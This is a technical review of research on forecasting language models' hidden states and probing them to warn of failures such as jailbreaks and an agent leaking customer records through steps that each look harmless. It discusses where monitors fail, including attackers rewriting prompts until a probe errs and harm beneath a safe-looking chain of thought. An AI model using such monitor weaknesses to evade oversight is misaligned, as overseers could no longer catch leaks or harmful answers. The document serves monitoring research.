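# Forecasting a neural network's future hidden states to warn of failures

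## Hidden states, trajectories and the case for forecasting them

Hidden-state forecasting is the attempt to predict a neural network's future hidden states, the numbers it computes internally, while it is still running. If these numbers drift towards a failure before it shows in the output, a forecast could warn a person or another program in time to stop it. Most of the work is on language models, which power chatbots, and on agents, which are language models that also call tools such as databases, file systems and email. Some of it is on robots.

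*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes the kind of failure such a warning would have to catch. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the company's database for customer records, reads the customers' emails, saves the data to a working file and sends the result, which includes the raw customer data, through an external email service. A checker that looked at each action alone would probably pass all of them, since each is an ordinary part of the job, but together they leak data. Dhodapkar and Pishori forecast such leaks from the agent's visible actions, while hidden-state methods try to forecast them from the network's internal states.

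### How a language model writes

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token from that distribution and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin (2026), *Speech and Language Processing*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. If the software draws "all", the model computes new probabilities for the token after it. An agent works the same way. It writes database queries and emails as tokens, the surrounding software recognises them and carries them out, and the tool's answer comes back as more text.

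Between the text and the probabilities sits a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more according to Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length, and each layer adds two corrections to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens and never from later ones. The other comes from a feedforward network, which processes the vector by itself. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write the update as

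h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Δ_ℓ(attention) + Δ_ℓ(feedforward)

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. This vector is the hidden state for that token at that layer; "activation" and "latent state" are other names for it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the hidden state into the probabilities for the next token. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta that turns up in many of these studies, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. A reply of 1,000 tokens therefore leaves behind 32,000 hidden states, or about 131 million numbers.

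Two things make hidden states hard to forecast. The last hidden state determines the probabilities for the next token but not which token is sampled, so unless the software always picks the most likely token, two runs with identical hidden states can diverge, one continuing with "all" and the other with "the". Attention also draws on every earlier token, so a forecaster that sees only the hidden state at the latest token is missing some of what the next one depends on.

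### Probes

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property from a hidden state. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each of the 4,096 numbers in the hidden state h by its own weight, adds the products and a constant b, and uses the sigmoid function σ to convert the total into a score s between 0 and 1: s = σ(w · h + b), where w is the list of weights. To train a probe, researchers run the language model on texts with known labels, store the hidden states from a chosen layer, and adjust w and b, but not the language model, so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible.

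Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes, some more complex than a linear probe, to recognise prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. Google has put similar probes into user-facing versions of its Gemini model. Probes are attractive because they add little to the cost of running the model. Gemini already computes its hidden states, so the only extra cost is the probe itself, whereas running a second language model of similar ability on every conversation could double the cost.

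A high score on test data shows that the property can be read from the hidden state, but not that the network uses the property or that the probe learned what the researcher intended. For example, a probe meant to detect leaks may have learned to detect runs with a lot of email.

### Time, layers and clocks

The hidden states of one run can be arranged in a grid, with a column for each token and a row for each layer. A trajectory over time follows one layer from token to token, along a row, while a trajectory across layers follows one token up a column. Authors use the same words for both, which causes confusion. The difference matters because only the trajectory over time gives anyone a chance to intervene.

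Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, study how the hidden state of a prompt's last token changes across layers. At every layer, they measure how closely it aligns with a direction that separates harmful prompts from safe ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the alignment for harmful prompts stays near zero for roughly the first eight layers and then climbs steadily to 0.4 or more, on a scale from −1 to 1. For benign prompts it stays flat or wobbles. A tiny classifier judges the prompt from the shape of that curve. The "onset layer" averages about 7 for jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safety training) and about 19 for social stereotypes. All 32 layers run before the model writes its first token, so this twelve-layer difference is one of depth and gives nobody twelve steps in which to act, even though terms like "dynamics" and "onset"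 suggest forecasting. The three phases that Lombardo and colleagues find in next-token prediction are also phases of depth.

Researchers record the hidden states in a trajectory after every token, every sentence or every agent turn, which is one round of output and tool response. Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, record one hidden state after each sentence. Their reason is that the jumps between tokens are small and mostly reflect syntax, while the jumps between sentences are orders of magnitude larger and track changes of meaning. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes a defence that looks for risk in how the hidden state changes across agent turns. It is meant to catch attacks whose steps are all permissible by themselves.

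The choice of clock changes what a forecast has to predict. Five steps ahead is a few words on the token clock, but on the agent-turn clock it can span everything from the database search to the sent email. A forecast across turns also has to account for outside information, because a tool's response joins the context and conditions every later turn (*Geometry of Divergence*, 2026). To forecast the agent's hidden state after the database search, a model would have to predict something about what the database returns.

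### Four tasks

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) defines the onset of a failure as its first token. If the tool call that mails out the customer records starts at token 1,840, an alarm at token 1,790 comes 50 tokens early. Someone has to decide where the failure starts, and the choice isn't always obvious. One could argue that the leak begins when the agent copies raw records into the file it is about to send, in which case the same alarm may be late.

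With an onset in place, four tasks come apart that papers often run together.

| Task | Question in the customer-records run | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the present state | Is the agent handling personal data now? | A property of this moment |
| Forecasting a later state | What will the hidden state be when the agent writes the email? | A vector |
| Forecasting a later failure | Will this run end in a leak? | A risk score before the onset |
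| Detecting a failure under way | Is the agent sending raw records now? | An alarm at or after the onset |

*Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs* (2026) uses a very simple forecast. It fits a straight line through the hidden states of the last three words, extends the line by one word, and measures the distance between the predicted and actual hidden states. This distance helps to predict how much effort people need to process the word, rather than whether the model will fail. More ambitious methods replace the straight line with a latent dynamics model, a separate and usually small model that learns to predict the next hidden state from earlier ones. Both approaches predict a vector, so warning of failures requires a further step to judge whether the predicted state, or the size of the error, indicates a problem.

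A monitor can predict a failure directly, without predicting future hidden states. *AERIC* (2026), a monitor for harmful dialogue, scores future hazard at each token from the current hidden state and a stored summary of the prompt. The main probe in *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) reads the last token of an agent's input, just before the agent starts to write, and scores whether the agent's next call will reveal a secret. Most of the research works this way. Few studies forecast the hidden states themselves and then use the forecast as an alarm.

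The same linear probe can read, forecast or detect, depending on the labels in its training data. De Negri and colleagues label every token as positive starting 256 tokens before the onset of the failure, which trains the probe to fire before the failure. If they had labeled only the tokens from the onset onward as positive, the same formula would have produced a detector. Other monitors judge a run only once it is complete, such as the one Jiao and Anderson built for agents in *Agent Safety From Within* (2026). Such a monitor is useful for an audit, but it judges too late to stop an agent from sending customer records outside the company.

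### Three measures

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a monitor scores a random failing run above a random healthy one, with ties counting half. Four failing runs and five healthy ones make 20 pairs. If the failing run scores higher in 18 of them and lower in the other two, the AUROC is 0.9. Random guessing gives 0.5 on average.

The false-alarm rate is the share of failure-free runs in which the monitor raises an alarm. If it raises an alarm in 5 of 100 failure-free runs, the rate is 5%. Counting runs is much stricter than counting tokens. If a monitor wrongly flagged one token in a thousand, and its false flags were independent, it would raise at least one alarm in about 98% of failure-free replies of 4,096 tokens.

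R-squared measures how well a model forecasts the hidden state by comparing the forecast's squared error with the squared error of always guessing the average state. If guessing the average gives a squared error of 100 and the forecast gives 32, R-squared is 0.68. A perfect forecast scores 1, and one no better than the average scores 0. Carson and Reisizadeh report about 0.51 for a single linear rule that predicts the next sentence's hidden state, and about 0.68 for a model that switches between four such rules. Neither number measures success at predicting failures. A model can predict most of the movement of the hidden states and still miss the part that matters for the leak.

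### Five premises

The case for forecasting hidden states as a safety measure needs five things to be true. They can fail separately.

1. Failures leave traces in the hidden states before they occur. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (2026) puts this as a hope: the hidden states may encode a propensity to misbehave, which a monitor could pick up without having to see the bad behaviour. The premise falls if monitors that read only states from before the onset do no better than chance. For some failures that seems likely on principle. If a malicious instruction arrives in a tool's answer and the agent obeys it at once, no earlier state can hold a trace of it. A weaker result would also hurt: if a monitor that reads only the transcript warns just as well, the traces are real but there is no need to open up the network to find them.

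2. The traces concern this run, and not merely its topic or the difficulty of its task. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show how easily the two get mixed up. An agent attempts two programming tasks ten times each, and solves one of them nine times and the other once. Now take a "predictor" that never looks at a run and gives each one the failure rate of its task. There are 100 pairs of a failed and a successful run. The predictor ranks 81 correctly, ties on the 18 pairs that come from the same task, and gets one wrong, for an AUROC of 0.90. Within either task it scores exactly 0.5. So the test is to compare runs of the same task, and the premise fails if the AUROC drops to 0.5 there. *The Agent Knew* (2026) adds a stricter control by pairing an unauthorised action with the same action in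 a twin scenario where the agent had permission. In the customer-records case, a monitor that objects equally to both emails has recognised emailing.

3. Forecasting the state adds something to reading the present one. This is the premise that sets hidden-state forecasting apart from the direct prediction of failures, which can do without it. There is a simple argument against it: a forecast computed from the states so far contains no information that those states lack, so a good enough probe on the same states could match it. Any gain has to come from somewhere else. A dynamics model learns from ordinary runs without failure labels, which matters when failures are rare, and once the next state arrives, the gap between forecast and fact is a signal of its own. If a direct probe with the same states and the same training runs warns as early, with as few false alarms, the forecast is an expensive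 detour.

4. The warning is early and rarely false. Both halves have to hold at one setting of the alarm threshold, because a monitor that fires at the first token of every run is never late. Rare failures make this hard. Suppose 20 runs in 1,000 end in a leak, and a monitor catches 18 of them before the onset with a false-alarm rate of 5%. It also stops 49 healthy runs, so nearly three alarms in four are false. Evidence against the premise would be first alarms that mostly come after the onset, or that precede it no more often than random alarms at the same false-alarm rate.

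5. Someone or something can act on the warning. Holding back an email until a person has looked at it is cheap. Telling an agent in the middle of a task that it is about to fail may throw it off a course that would have ended well. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, turn this into a break-even condition. Let p be the share of runs that fail without intervention, r the share of those that the intervention rescues, and d the share of otherwise successful runs that it ruins. Success rises by p·r − (1 − p)·d, which is positive only if p > d/(r + d). With r at 30% and d at 10%, intervening pays only where more than a quarter of runs would have failed anyway. An accurate monitor whose alarms leave the success rate where it was, or lower it, would refute the premise for that agent and that kind of intervention, however early the alarms came. Leaks need a separate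 count, since a company may gladly lose some finished tasks to keep its customer records at home.

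## What the current hidden state reveals about later output

The search for early traces in the hidden states began with the next few tokens and later moved on to whole replies.

### A few tokens ahead

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tried to predict what GPT-J-6B, an open language model with 28 layers, would write after the next token, using a single hidden state. Given "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New York City". The hidden state at "in" has to produce "New", but it is less obvious whether the same vector already contains "York", because GPT-J runs through all its layers again before it writes that word.

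The first experiments used linear maps. One map turns the hidden state at the token "in" into a score for each of the 50,400 tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. Another predicts the final-layer hidden state one position later, and GPT-J's output matrix converts that prediction into a token. Only the second map strictly forecasts a hidden state, and it did about as well as the first.

In their other method, they ran GPT-J on an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", replaced the hidden state at its last token with the one from "in", and let the model continue. If it then generates text about New York, the information must have come from that one vector. With ordinary prompts, this worked no better than the linear maps. Accuracy roughly doubled when they replaced the prompt's words with ten vectors trained to make the continuation match GPT-J's original output.

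The study's often-quoted figure of "more than 48%" comes from this trained version at its best layer. It is the share of test positions where the method's top guess for a later token matched GPT-J's own top choice, whether or not that choice was correct. Predicting the token after next from simple counts of which token tends to follow another gives 20.1%.

Two experimental choices raise the 48% accuracy. Pal and colleagues tested only at positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and these are the more predictable stretches of text. The transplant method also receives the tokens in between, so it has already received "New" when it predicts "York". Accuracy for the token after next was 95% where GPT-J was more than 90% confident and 26% where its confidence was below 30%. The experiments show that a hidden state holds information about more than the next token, but they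 stop at the fourth token, which would give only a fraction of a second's warning of a failure.

### Preparation or by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) offers two explanations for why the current hidden state contains information about later output. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with later tokens, even though it is useless for the next one. In breadcrumbs, the model computes only what is useful for the next token, and this happens to help with later ones too.

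To tell the two apart, Wu and colleagues changed the training. Training normally adjusts what a model computes at each position to improve every later prediction as well as the next one. They blocked the influence of those later predictions, which produced a "myopic" model that never learned to prepare. How much worse it predicts than an ordinary model measures pre-caching. On an artificial task that rewards preparation, where the model must occasionally output a sum over the sines of ten earlier inputs, the myopic model did little better than always answering zero, while the ordinary model was nearly perfect. The difference is much smaller on ordinary text with the small model GPT-2, where the prediction error (cross-entropy, lower is better) is 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, against 5.33 for a version that cannot look back at earlier tokens. The gap grows with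 model size, and Wu and colleagues no longer call it negligible at 2.8 billion parameters.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports the breadcrumbs hypothesis for a newer model, Google's Gemma 2. Linear maps that predicted tokens up to five positions further on relied more on features that serve the next token than on pre-cached features. The task also seems to affect how far ahead the information reaches. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models trained on strings from an artificial grammar held information mostly about the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held considerable information about much later tokens.

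The best-known case of real planning is a rhyme. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Candidate rhymes were active inside the model as early as the line break, before it had written any of the second line (Time, *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*). When the researchers removed the "rabbit" concept from the hidden states, or inserted another such as "green", the model wrote a different line (IBM, *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box*). This is much better evidence than a probe score, because it shows that the model uses the early state to write the later words. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) applied simpler tests for planning to many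 models, and steering the hidden states changed answers to questions as well as rhymes.

A monitor can use both breadcrumbs and plans, but they probably differ in how far ahead they let it predict. Breadcrumbs should help for as long as the present and the later event share something, such as a topic or a type of task. A plan could help the monitor predict further ahead, but only if the model has made one. An agent that has not yet decided how it will share the customer feedback has no plan to leak the records, so the monitor cannot detect one.

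### Whole replies, from the prompt alone

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) predicted properties of the whole reply rather than individual tokens. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt and trained a linear probe on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, at layer 18 of 32, to predict something about the reply that anyone could check once it was finished. The probe gives its score before the model writes any of the reply.

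Ashok and May first tried to predict a model's eventual answer to a multiple-choice question when it had instructions to explain its reasoning before answering. They also tried to predict whether it would refuse a request, break a required output format, or give a low-confidence answer. The probe may abstain, and they aimed for 90% accuracy on the prompts where it does not. For refusals, it made a prediction on 83% of prompts in a set that mixed malicious and harmless requests, but on only 44% and 15% of prompts in two sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, with accuracy above 90% in all three cases. For errors in a required JSON format, it made a prediction on a little over 8% of prompts in two datasets and on none in the third. For low-confidence answers, it did so on around 4%.

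In text classification, a probe's prediction can replace the model's reply when the probe is confident. Across 27 datasets, this saved 65% of the computation on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4 points. So for many of these questions, the written explanation did not change an answer that could already be predicted from the prompt's hidden state.

The probe's accuracy was near random when it had to predict whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be *wrong*. Ashok and May suggest that a probe cannot find information the model lacks, and if the model had information that ruled out option B, it would presumably have picked another option. Many failures are of this kind, with no internal sign of a mistake. Probes on the first quarter of the question's tokens were also near random, and accuracy jumped at the very end of the prompt. Longer replies were slightly harder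 to predict, with a reported correlation of about −0.06. Probes were more accurate on larger models, up to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

The final version of *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* adds the most important result for safety: a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%, so about nine of every 100 attacks that would have succeeded still do. This figure is not the system's accuracy, because it doesn't count the harmless requests the system blocks, and a filter could reach 100% by blocking every prompt.

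### What conformal prediction guarantees

Ashok and May use conformal prediction, a statistical method, to decide when the probe should commit to a prediction. The method turns a classifier's scores, which may be badly calibrated, into predictions with a known error rate.

1. Set aside some prompts that played no part in training the probe, and record what the model did on each. Say there are nine, and the two possible outcomes are "complies" and "refuses".
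2. For each prompt, compute s = 1 − p, where p is the probability that the probe gave to what actually happened. A high s means the probe was badly wrong. Suppose the nine values, in order, are 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.70.
3. Choose a tolerated error rate α, here 20%. With n prompts, the threshold is the value at rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. That is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.40.
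4. For a new prompt, keep every outcome whose s would be at most 0.40, in other words every outcome with a probability of at least 0.60. If the probe gives "refuses" 0.85, the prediction is "refuses". If it gives 0.55 and 0.45, neither outcome qualifies and the system abstains.

The set of kept outcomes is guaranteed to contain the true one at least 80% of the time. If the new prompt and the other nine all come from the same source in no particular order, the new prompt's s is equally likely to hold any rank from first to tenth among the ten values, so it is among the eight smallest with a probability of 80%. The guarantee holds even if the probe is bad, but a bad probe produces sets that are too large to be useful.

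The condition about order, called exchangeability, is that shuffling the old and new prompts must not change how probable the collection is. A new style of jailbreak violates it, and so does an attacker who keeps rewriting a prompt until the probe gets it wrong. After such a shift the 80% may still hold, but it is no longer guaranteed. Ashok and May tested probes on datasets left out of training and calibration. Replacing the model's answers with the probe's then lowered accuracy by 2.3 points on average, which is encouraging for ordinary shifts between one quiz and another but is little evidence about attackers.

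Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average over all prompts. If 5% of prompts lead to a jailbreak, a probe that always predicts good behaviour is right 95% of the time, so it meets a 90% target while missing every jailbreak.

The guarantee also does not cover the accuracy of the definite predictions. Suppose that for 80 of 100 prompts the set contains both outcomes, which is always correct but amounts to abstaining, and that half of the 20 definite predictions are wrong. The set contains the true outcome for 90 of the 100 prompts, as promised, but a definite prediction is right only half the time. Operators want the definite predictions to be accurate, and in the first version of their study Ashok and May aim for this directly with a different rule. They look for the lowest confidence threshold at which at least 90% of the definite predictions on the held-out prompts are right.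 If the probe is right on 176 of 200 prompts above a threshold of 0.80 (88%) and on 136 of 150 above 0.85 (91%), they choose 0.85. This is sensible, but the ranking proof doesn't apply to it. The 90% is an estimate from a limited sample, and because the threshold was chosen for passing on that sample, accuracy may be lower on other prompts. On the JSON task, it fell as low as 84%.

### Probes read during reasoning

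Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and much can change along the way. This gives a monitor more to read and more time before the answer arrives.

*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (2025) measures how a probe's forecast of the final answer's safety improves as the reasoning proceeds. It scores the forecast by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of unsafe answers that the probe catches. For two versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, F1 rises in a straight line from 50 with none of the reasoning to between 75 and 80 with all of it. An operator who wants to stop the model halfway therefore has to accept a forecast that scores about midway between those values. The F1 score from guessing depends on how common unsafe answers are, so 50 is not necessarily chance level. Probes trained only on complete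 chains of thought did better on partial ones than probes trained for that purpose.

Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, using seven reasoning models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The task was again to predict whether the final answer would be harmful. They evaluated a probe at every token of the prompt and the chain of thought, and called the resulting series a "probe trajectory", though it consists of scores rather than hidden states.

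The probe's performance depended heavily on how it combined tokens. A probe that read only the latest token had an average AUROC of 0.72. Its score was noisy, moving by an average of 0.26 from one token to the next on a scale from 0 to 1, so the result depended on which token it read. Max-pooling fixes this, and the max-pooled probe reached an average AUROC of 0.925. A small network first converts each hidden state into a list of features, and the probe keeps the highest value of each feature so far. If a feature takes the values 0.1, 0.9 and 0.2 on three successive tokens, the last-token probe uses 0.2 and the max-pooled probe uses 0.9. A brief sign of trouble early in the reasoning therefore still affects later scores, although the score can fall because some features are evidence against harm.

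In an earlier abstract covering four models, Chrabąszcz and colleagues reported that averaging over tokens failed as badly as reading only the last token. With seven models, averaging reaches 0.913, so the important thing is to pool across tokens in some way. Max-pooling still separates harmful answers (median score 0.80) from benign ones (0.005) more cleanly.

They also trained a second classifier on the shape of the series rather than a single score, using features such as its trend, its volatility and where it settles. In 34 of 112 combinations of model, training data and test data, the ordinary probe's AUROC was below 0.70, and the second classifier raised it by 0.217 on average. It added little where the probe was already good. Mathematical errors were harder to predict. The pooled probe's AUROC was between 0.66 and 0.76 on one set of problems and between 0.31 and 0.76 on another. An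 AUROC of 0.31 means the probe mostly ranked right and wrong answers in reverse order. For mathematics, the forecast from the shape of the series was nearly as good after 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while forecasts of harm kept improving. Most of the harm figures, including the 0.925, use the whole chain of thought, so they describe a warning that arrives just before the answer.

### The kind of prompt or the coming behaviour

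A probe that only recognises dangerous prompts will appear to forecast dangerous answers wherever such prompts tend to produce them. Suppose 60 of 100 malicious prompts succeed and none of 100 harmless prompts leads to harm. A probe that scores every malicious prompt 1 and every harmless prompt 0 has an AUROC of 0.86, even though it can't distinguish the attacks that will succeed from those that will fail.

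A probe that reads only the prompt cannot distinguish a run that ends in refusal from one that ends in compliance when sampling causes the difference, because both runs start from the same hidden state. At best, it can estimate how often the prompt leads to failure. That estimate is useful for deciding which prompts to examine more closely, but it does not satisfy the second premise, that the traces concern this particular run.

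*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) shows how hard it is to distinguish the two readings. Garg and Beck corrupted questions by deleting, replacing or misspelling words or by inserting irrelevant sentences, then tested whether five models with 1 to 32 billion parameters still answered correctly. For example, deleting half the words from a question about which skin surface produces the most heat when George rubs his hands left "George wants to hands rubbing. skin will the?" A linear probe on the last prompt token, after only the first layer, predicted failure with a mean AUROC of 0.749 to 0.797, depending on the model. Flagging the riskiest 10% of inputs caught 16.4% to 33.4% of all failures, and the models failed on 57.6% to 76.6% of the flagged inputs.

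Those catch rates are better than they look. If 400 of 1,000 inputs fail, a perfect monitor that may flag only 100 of them catches a quarter of the failures. Still, at least two in three failures go unflagged. The AUROC has a more basic weakness because it pools light and heavy damage, from 10% to 100% of the text. Heavily damaged questions fail more often, so a probe that only measured damage would do well. To control for this, Garg and Beck compared cases with equal damage in small models they trained on number sequences, and still predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.95. But that method needs the undamaged input, which a monitor in use doesn't have. They also point out that damage and failure can't be the same signal, because detecting damage is nearly perfect from the first layers while predicting failure is not. Failure could still depend on damage plus a lot of noise, though.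 Later layers added little to the forecast, which also suggests that the probe measures the state of the question more than anything the model has computed from it.

The jailbreak evidence has the same gap. In the first version of their refusal test, Ashok and May mixed malicious and harmless requests and told the model to refuse the malicious ones, so a detector of malice would predict most refusals. Results from Chrabąszcz and colleagues allow an unusually direct check. They trained some probes without using the model's behaviour, on texts already labelled harmful or harmless and placed in a template that asks the model whether harm is present. On the five Llama and Qwen models, these probes forecast harmful answers almost as well as probes trained on what each model actually did, with AUROCs of 0.945 to 0.966 against 0.957 to 0.972. Chrabąszcz and colleagues see this as an efficient way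 to train probes, but it also means that recognising harmful content is enough for nearly all of the forecast on these models. On the two Gemma 4 models, however, training on actual behaviour raised the AUROC from 0.862 to 0.963 and from 0.817 to 0.934, so the hidden states may also contain information about each model's own behaviour.

Several controls can separate the two readings. The simplest is to compare only similar cases: only malicious prompts, only questions with the same amount of damage, or repeated runs of one prompt with a probe applied to the reasoning. Another is to predict the outcome from the text alone, without the hidden states. Chrabąszcz and colleagues had other language models do this from the chain of thought, and the best of them scored 0.08 to 0.21 lower in AUROC than the max-pooled probes trained on actual behaviour. The comparison is slightly uneven because the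 probes also covered the prompt, but it suggests that the hidden states contain information that a reader of the reasoning misses.

Predicting a harmful answer when the chain of thought looks safe is a harder test. This combination occurred in 3 to 12% of the samples, and the probes caught roughly 40% of these cases at a 5% false-alarm rate. The visible reasoning doesn't help predict the harm in these cases, though the prompt still may.

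The remaining control is to change the feature that the probe reads, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether the behaviour changes too. This also helps in choosing features for a predictor. Huang et al. (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that predictors built on features the model demonstrably uses did better on inputs unlike the training data than predictors built on whatever features correlate with the outcome. Conformal guarantees no longer hold on such inputs.

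## Models of how hidden states change over time

Whether forecasting a network's hidden states adds anything to probing its current one depends largely on how good latent dynamics models are.

### Building a dynamics model

Researchers first decide which hidden states to record. Studies of reasoning usually record one per sentence, at the last token, where attention has already brought in information from the whole sentence. In *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026) found that the next state was harder to predict when they averaged over all the tokens in a sentence. They prefer a middle layer, such as layer 22 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, because they think the early layers have not yet organised the reasoning and the last ones mostly reflect the next token. Carson and Reisizadeh use the final layer.

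Models that predict how one token's hidden state changes from layer to layer score far better. Kayal and Dashti (2026), in *Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces*, fitted a single linear map to the change from each layer to the next and explained about 99% of the variance. But no sampling happens between layers, so these scores don't measure how well anyone can forecast the next sentence.

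The next step is to shrink the vectors so that the dynamics model has fewer weights to learn. A linear map between two hidden states of 4,096 numbers has about 16.8 million weights, while a map between two vectors of 40 numbers has 1,600. The usual tool is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the few directions along which the recorded states vary most. This is risky for safety work, because an approaching leak might show up only in a direction with little variance, which PCA would discard before the dynamics model is trained.

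Projecting hidden states to fewer dimensions can also make the future harder to predict, just as a photograph of a pendulum shows where it is but not which way it is swinging. In *One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model*, Wang, Cai and Hong (2026) consider a point that moves round a circle when only one of its two coordinates is visible. They prove that the coordinate's current value does not determine its next value, but its last two values do. A dynamics model that reads the last few states may therefore recover some of the information lost in the projection.

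Harrasse and colleagues replace PCA with a small network called CEBRA, which learns to place neighbouring sentences of a solution close together and distant ones far apart. This training could itself create the smoothness the method is supposed to find. When they retrained CEBRA on random pairs of sentences that were not neighbours, the differences they had found between types of model remained. However, an R-squared measured in a learned space isn't comparable with one measured after PCA.

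After choosing the vectors, researchers fit a rule for the transition from one state to the next and test it on held-out runs. They give the rule the true current state, have it predict the next one, and measure the error, usually as R-squared, which uses the average state as its baseline. A "no change" forecast, which repeats the current state, is a harder baseline to beat. If hidden states move slowly, this forecast can get a high R-squared without modeling the dynamics.

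### From one linear map to four regimes

The study by Carson and Reisizadeh is the most complete example. They collected about 9,800 trajectories from eight open models with 2 to 70 billion parameters as the models answered questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. The trajectories contain about 40,000 transitions from one sentence to the next, an average of only about four each. They left out transitions in which the state barely moved. This makes the data cleaner, but when a monitor is in use, there is no way to know in advance that the next step will be a large one.

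Their simplest model is one linear map for everything:

h_(t+1) ≈ A h_t + c

Here h_t is the hidden state after sentence t, the matrix A mixes its numbers, and c is a constant shift. This rule reaches an R-squared of 0.51. Its errors formed several clumps, as if the rule were averaging over different kinds of step. They should have looked like a single cloud of noise if the rule had captured all the structure.

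So Carson and Reisizadeh let the rule change during a run. Their switching linear model has four regimes, each with its own drift and noise:

h_(t+1) = h_t + V(M_r Vᵀh_t + b_r) + ε_r

Vᵀ converts the hidden state into 40 PCA coordinates, which account for about half of the variance, and V converts the result back. The regime at that step is r. The drift, shown in brackets, consists of a constant term b_r and a term M_r Vᵀh_t that depends on the current state. The noise ε_r is whatever the drift does not explain, and some regimes are noisier than others. A separate table gives the probability of moving from each regime to each of the others at the next sentence.

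Suppose the state has one coordinate instead of 40, and regime 1 has M = −0.5 and b = 2. A state at 10 has a drift of −5 + 2 = −3, so the forecast is 7. Further steps in this regime would bring it closer to 4, where the drift is zero. Regime 2 has M = 0.1 and b = 1, which moves the same state from 10 to 12 and keeps increasing it with each further step. The regime isn't directly observable, so the model assigns a probability to each one. If these are 70% for regime 1 and 30% for regime 2, the forecast is 0.7 × 7 + 0.3 × 12 = 8.5.

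Fitting alternates between two calculations until the estimates barely change. The first estimates how probable each regime was at each step, given the current estimates of the drifts and noises. The second refits each regime's drift by linear regression, with more weight on the steps that probably belong to that regime.

On held-out runs, the switching model's R-squared is 0.68 in the study's text but 0.74 in its comparison table. In that table, a version with a single regime scores 0.58, and one that switches between four regimes without shrinking the vectors scores 0.60. A version in which each regime has only its fixed push scores lowest, at 0.35. That version is close to a "no change" forecast, so its low score supports the full model by indicating that the states move and that their current position helps predict where they go.

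Carson and Reisizadeh suggest that the regimes correspond to phases such as breaking a problem down, assembling an answer, exploring, or being stuck in a failure loop. They fit the regimes without failure labels, so "failure loop" is an interpretation. Harrasse and colleagues had another language model label each sentence by its role in the solution. In their smallest model, one regime contained 78% of the sentences that dealt with uncertainty and 68% of those that checked earlier work. This supports the idea that regimes reflect kinds of reasoning, but a self-checking regime does not by itself show that something is going wrong.

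### Hindsight and smaller gains

The forecast of 8.5 in the example depends on the regime probabilities, and it is unclear how Carson and Reisizadeh computed them. Their text defines the probabilities from the states up to the present. But the algorithm they name, forward-backward, also works backward from the end of the run, and their appendix conditions on the whole run. If the reported scores use these whole-run probabilities, the forecasts used information from the states they were meant to predict.

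Such a hint can raise the R-squared a lot. Suppose a coordinate moves by +2 or −2 with equal probability, and each direction has its own regime. Before the move, the best forecast is no movement, which gives an R-squared of 0 for the change. Someone who assigns the regime after seeing the move "predicts" it perfectly and gets 1. The effect in the real data is probably much smaller, but its size can't be determined from the study. Harrasse and colleagues note that the backward pass is impossible while a model is still writing, so when they had to identify regimes live, they assigned each state to the regime with the nearest centre.

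They also find a smaller gain from switching. On two sets of maths problems, their switching model improved R-squared over one linear map by 0.035 to 0.116, compared with 0.17 in the text of the earlier study. When they shuffled the sentences within each solution, the switching model did worse than the linear map in every case, so the regimes depend on the order of events. Their overall R-squared is also lower. At middle layers it is 0.45 to 0.65 for ordinary base models and 0.24 to 0.48 for versions of the same models trained to reason at length. The lower range for reasoning models is a problem for monitoring because most current agents run on models of this kind.

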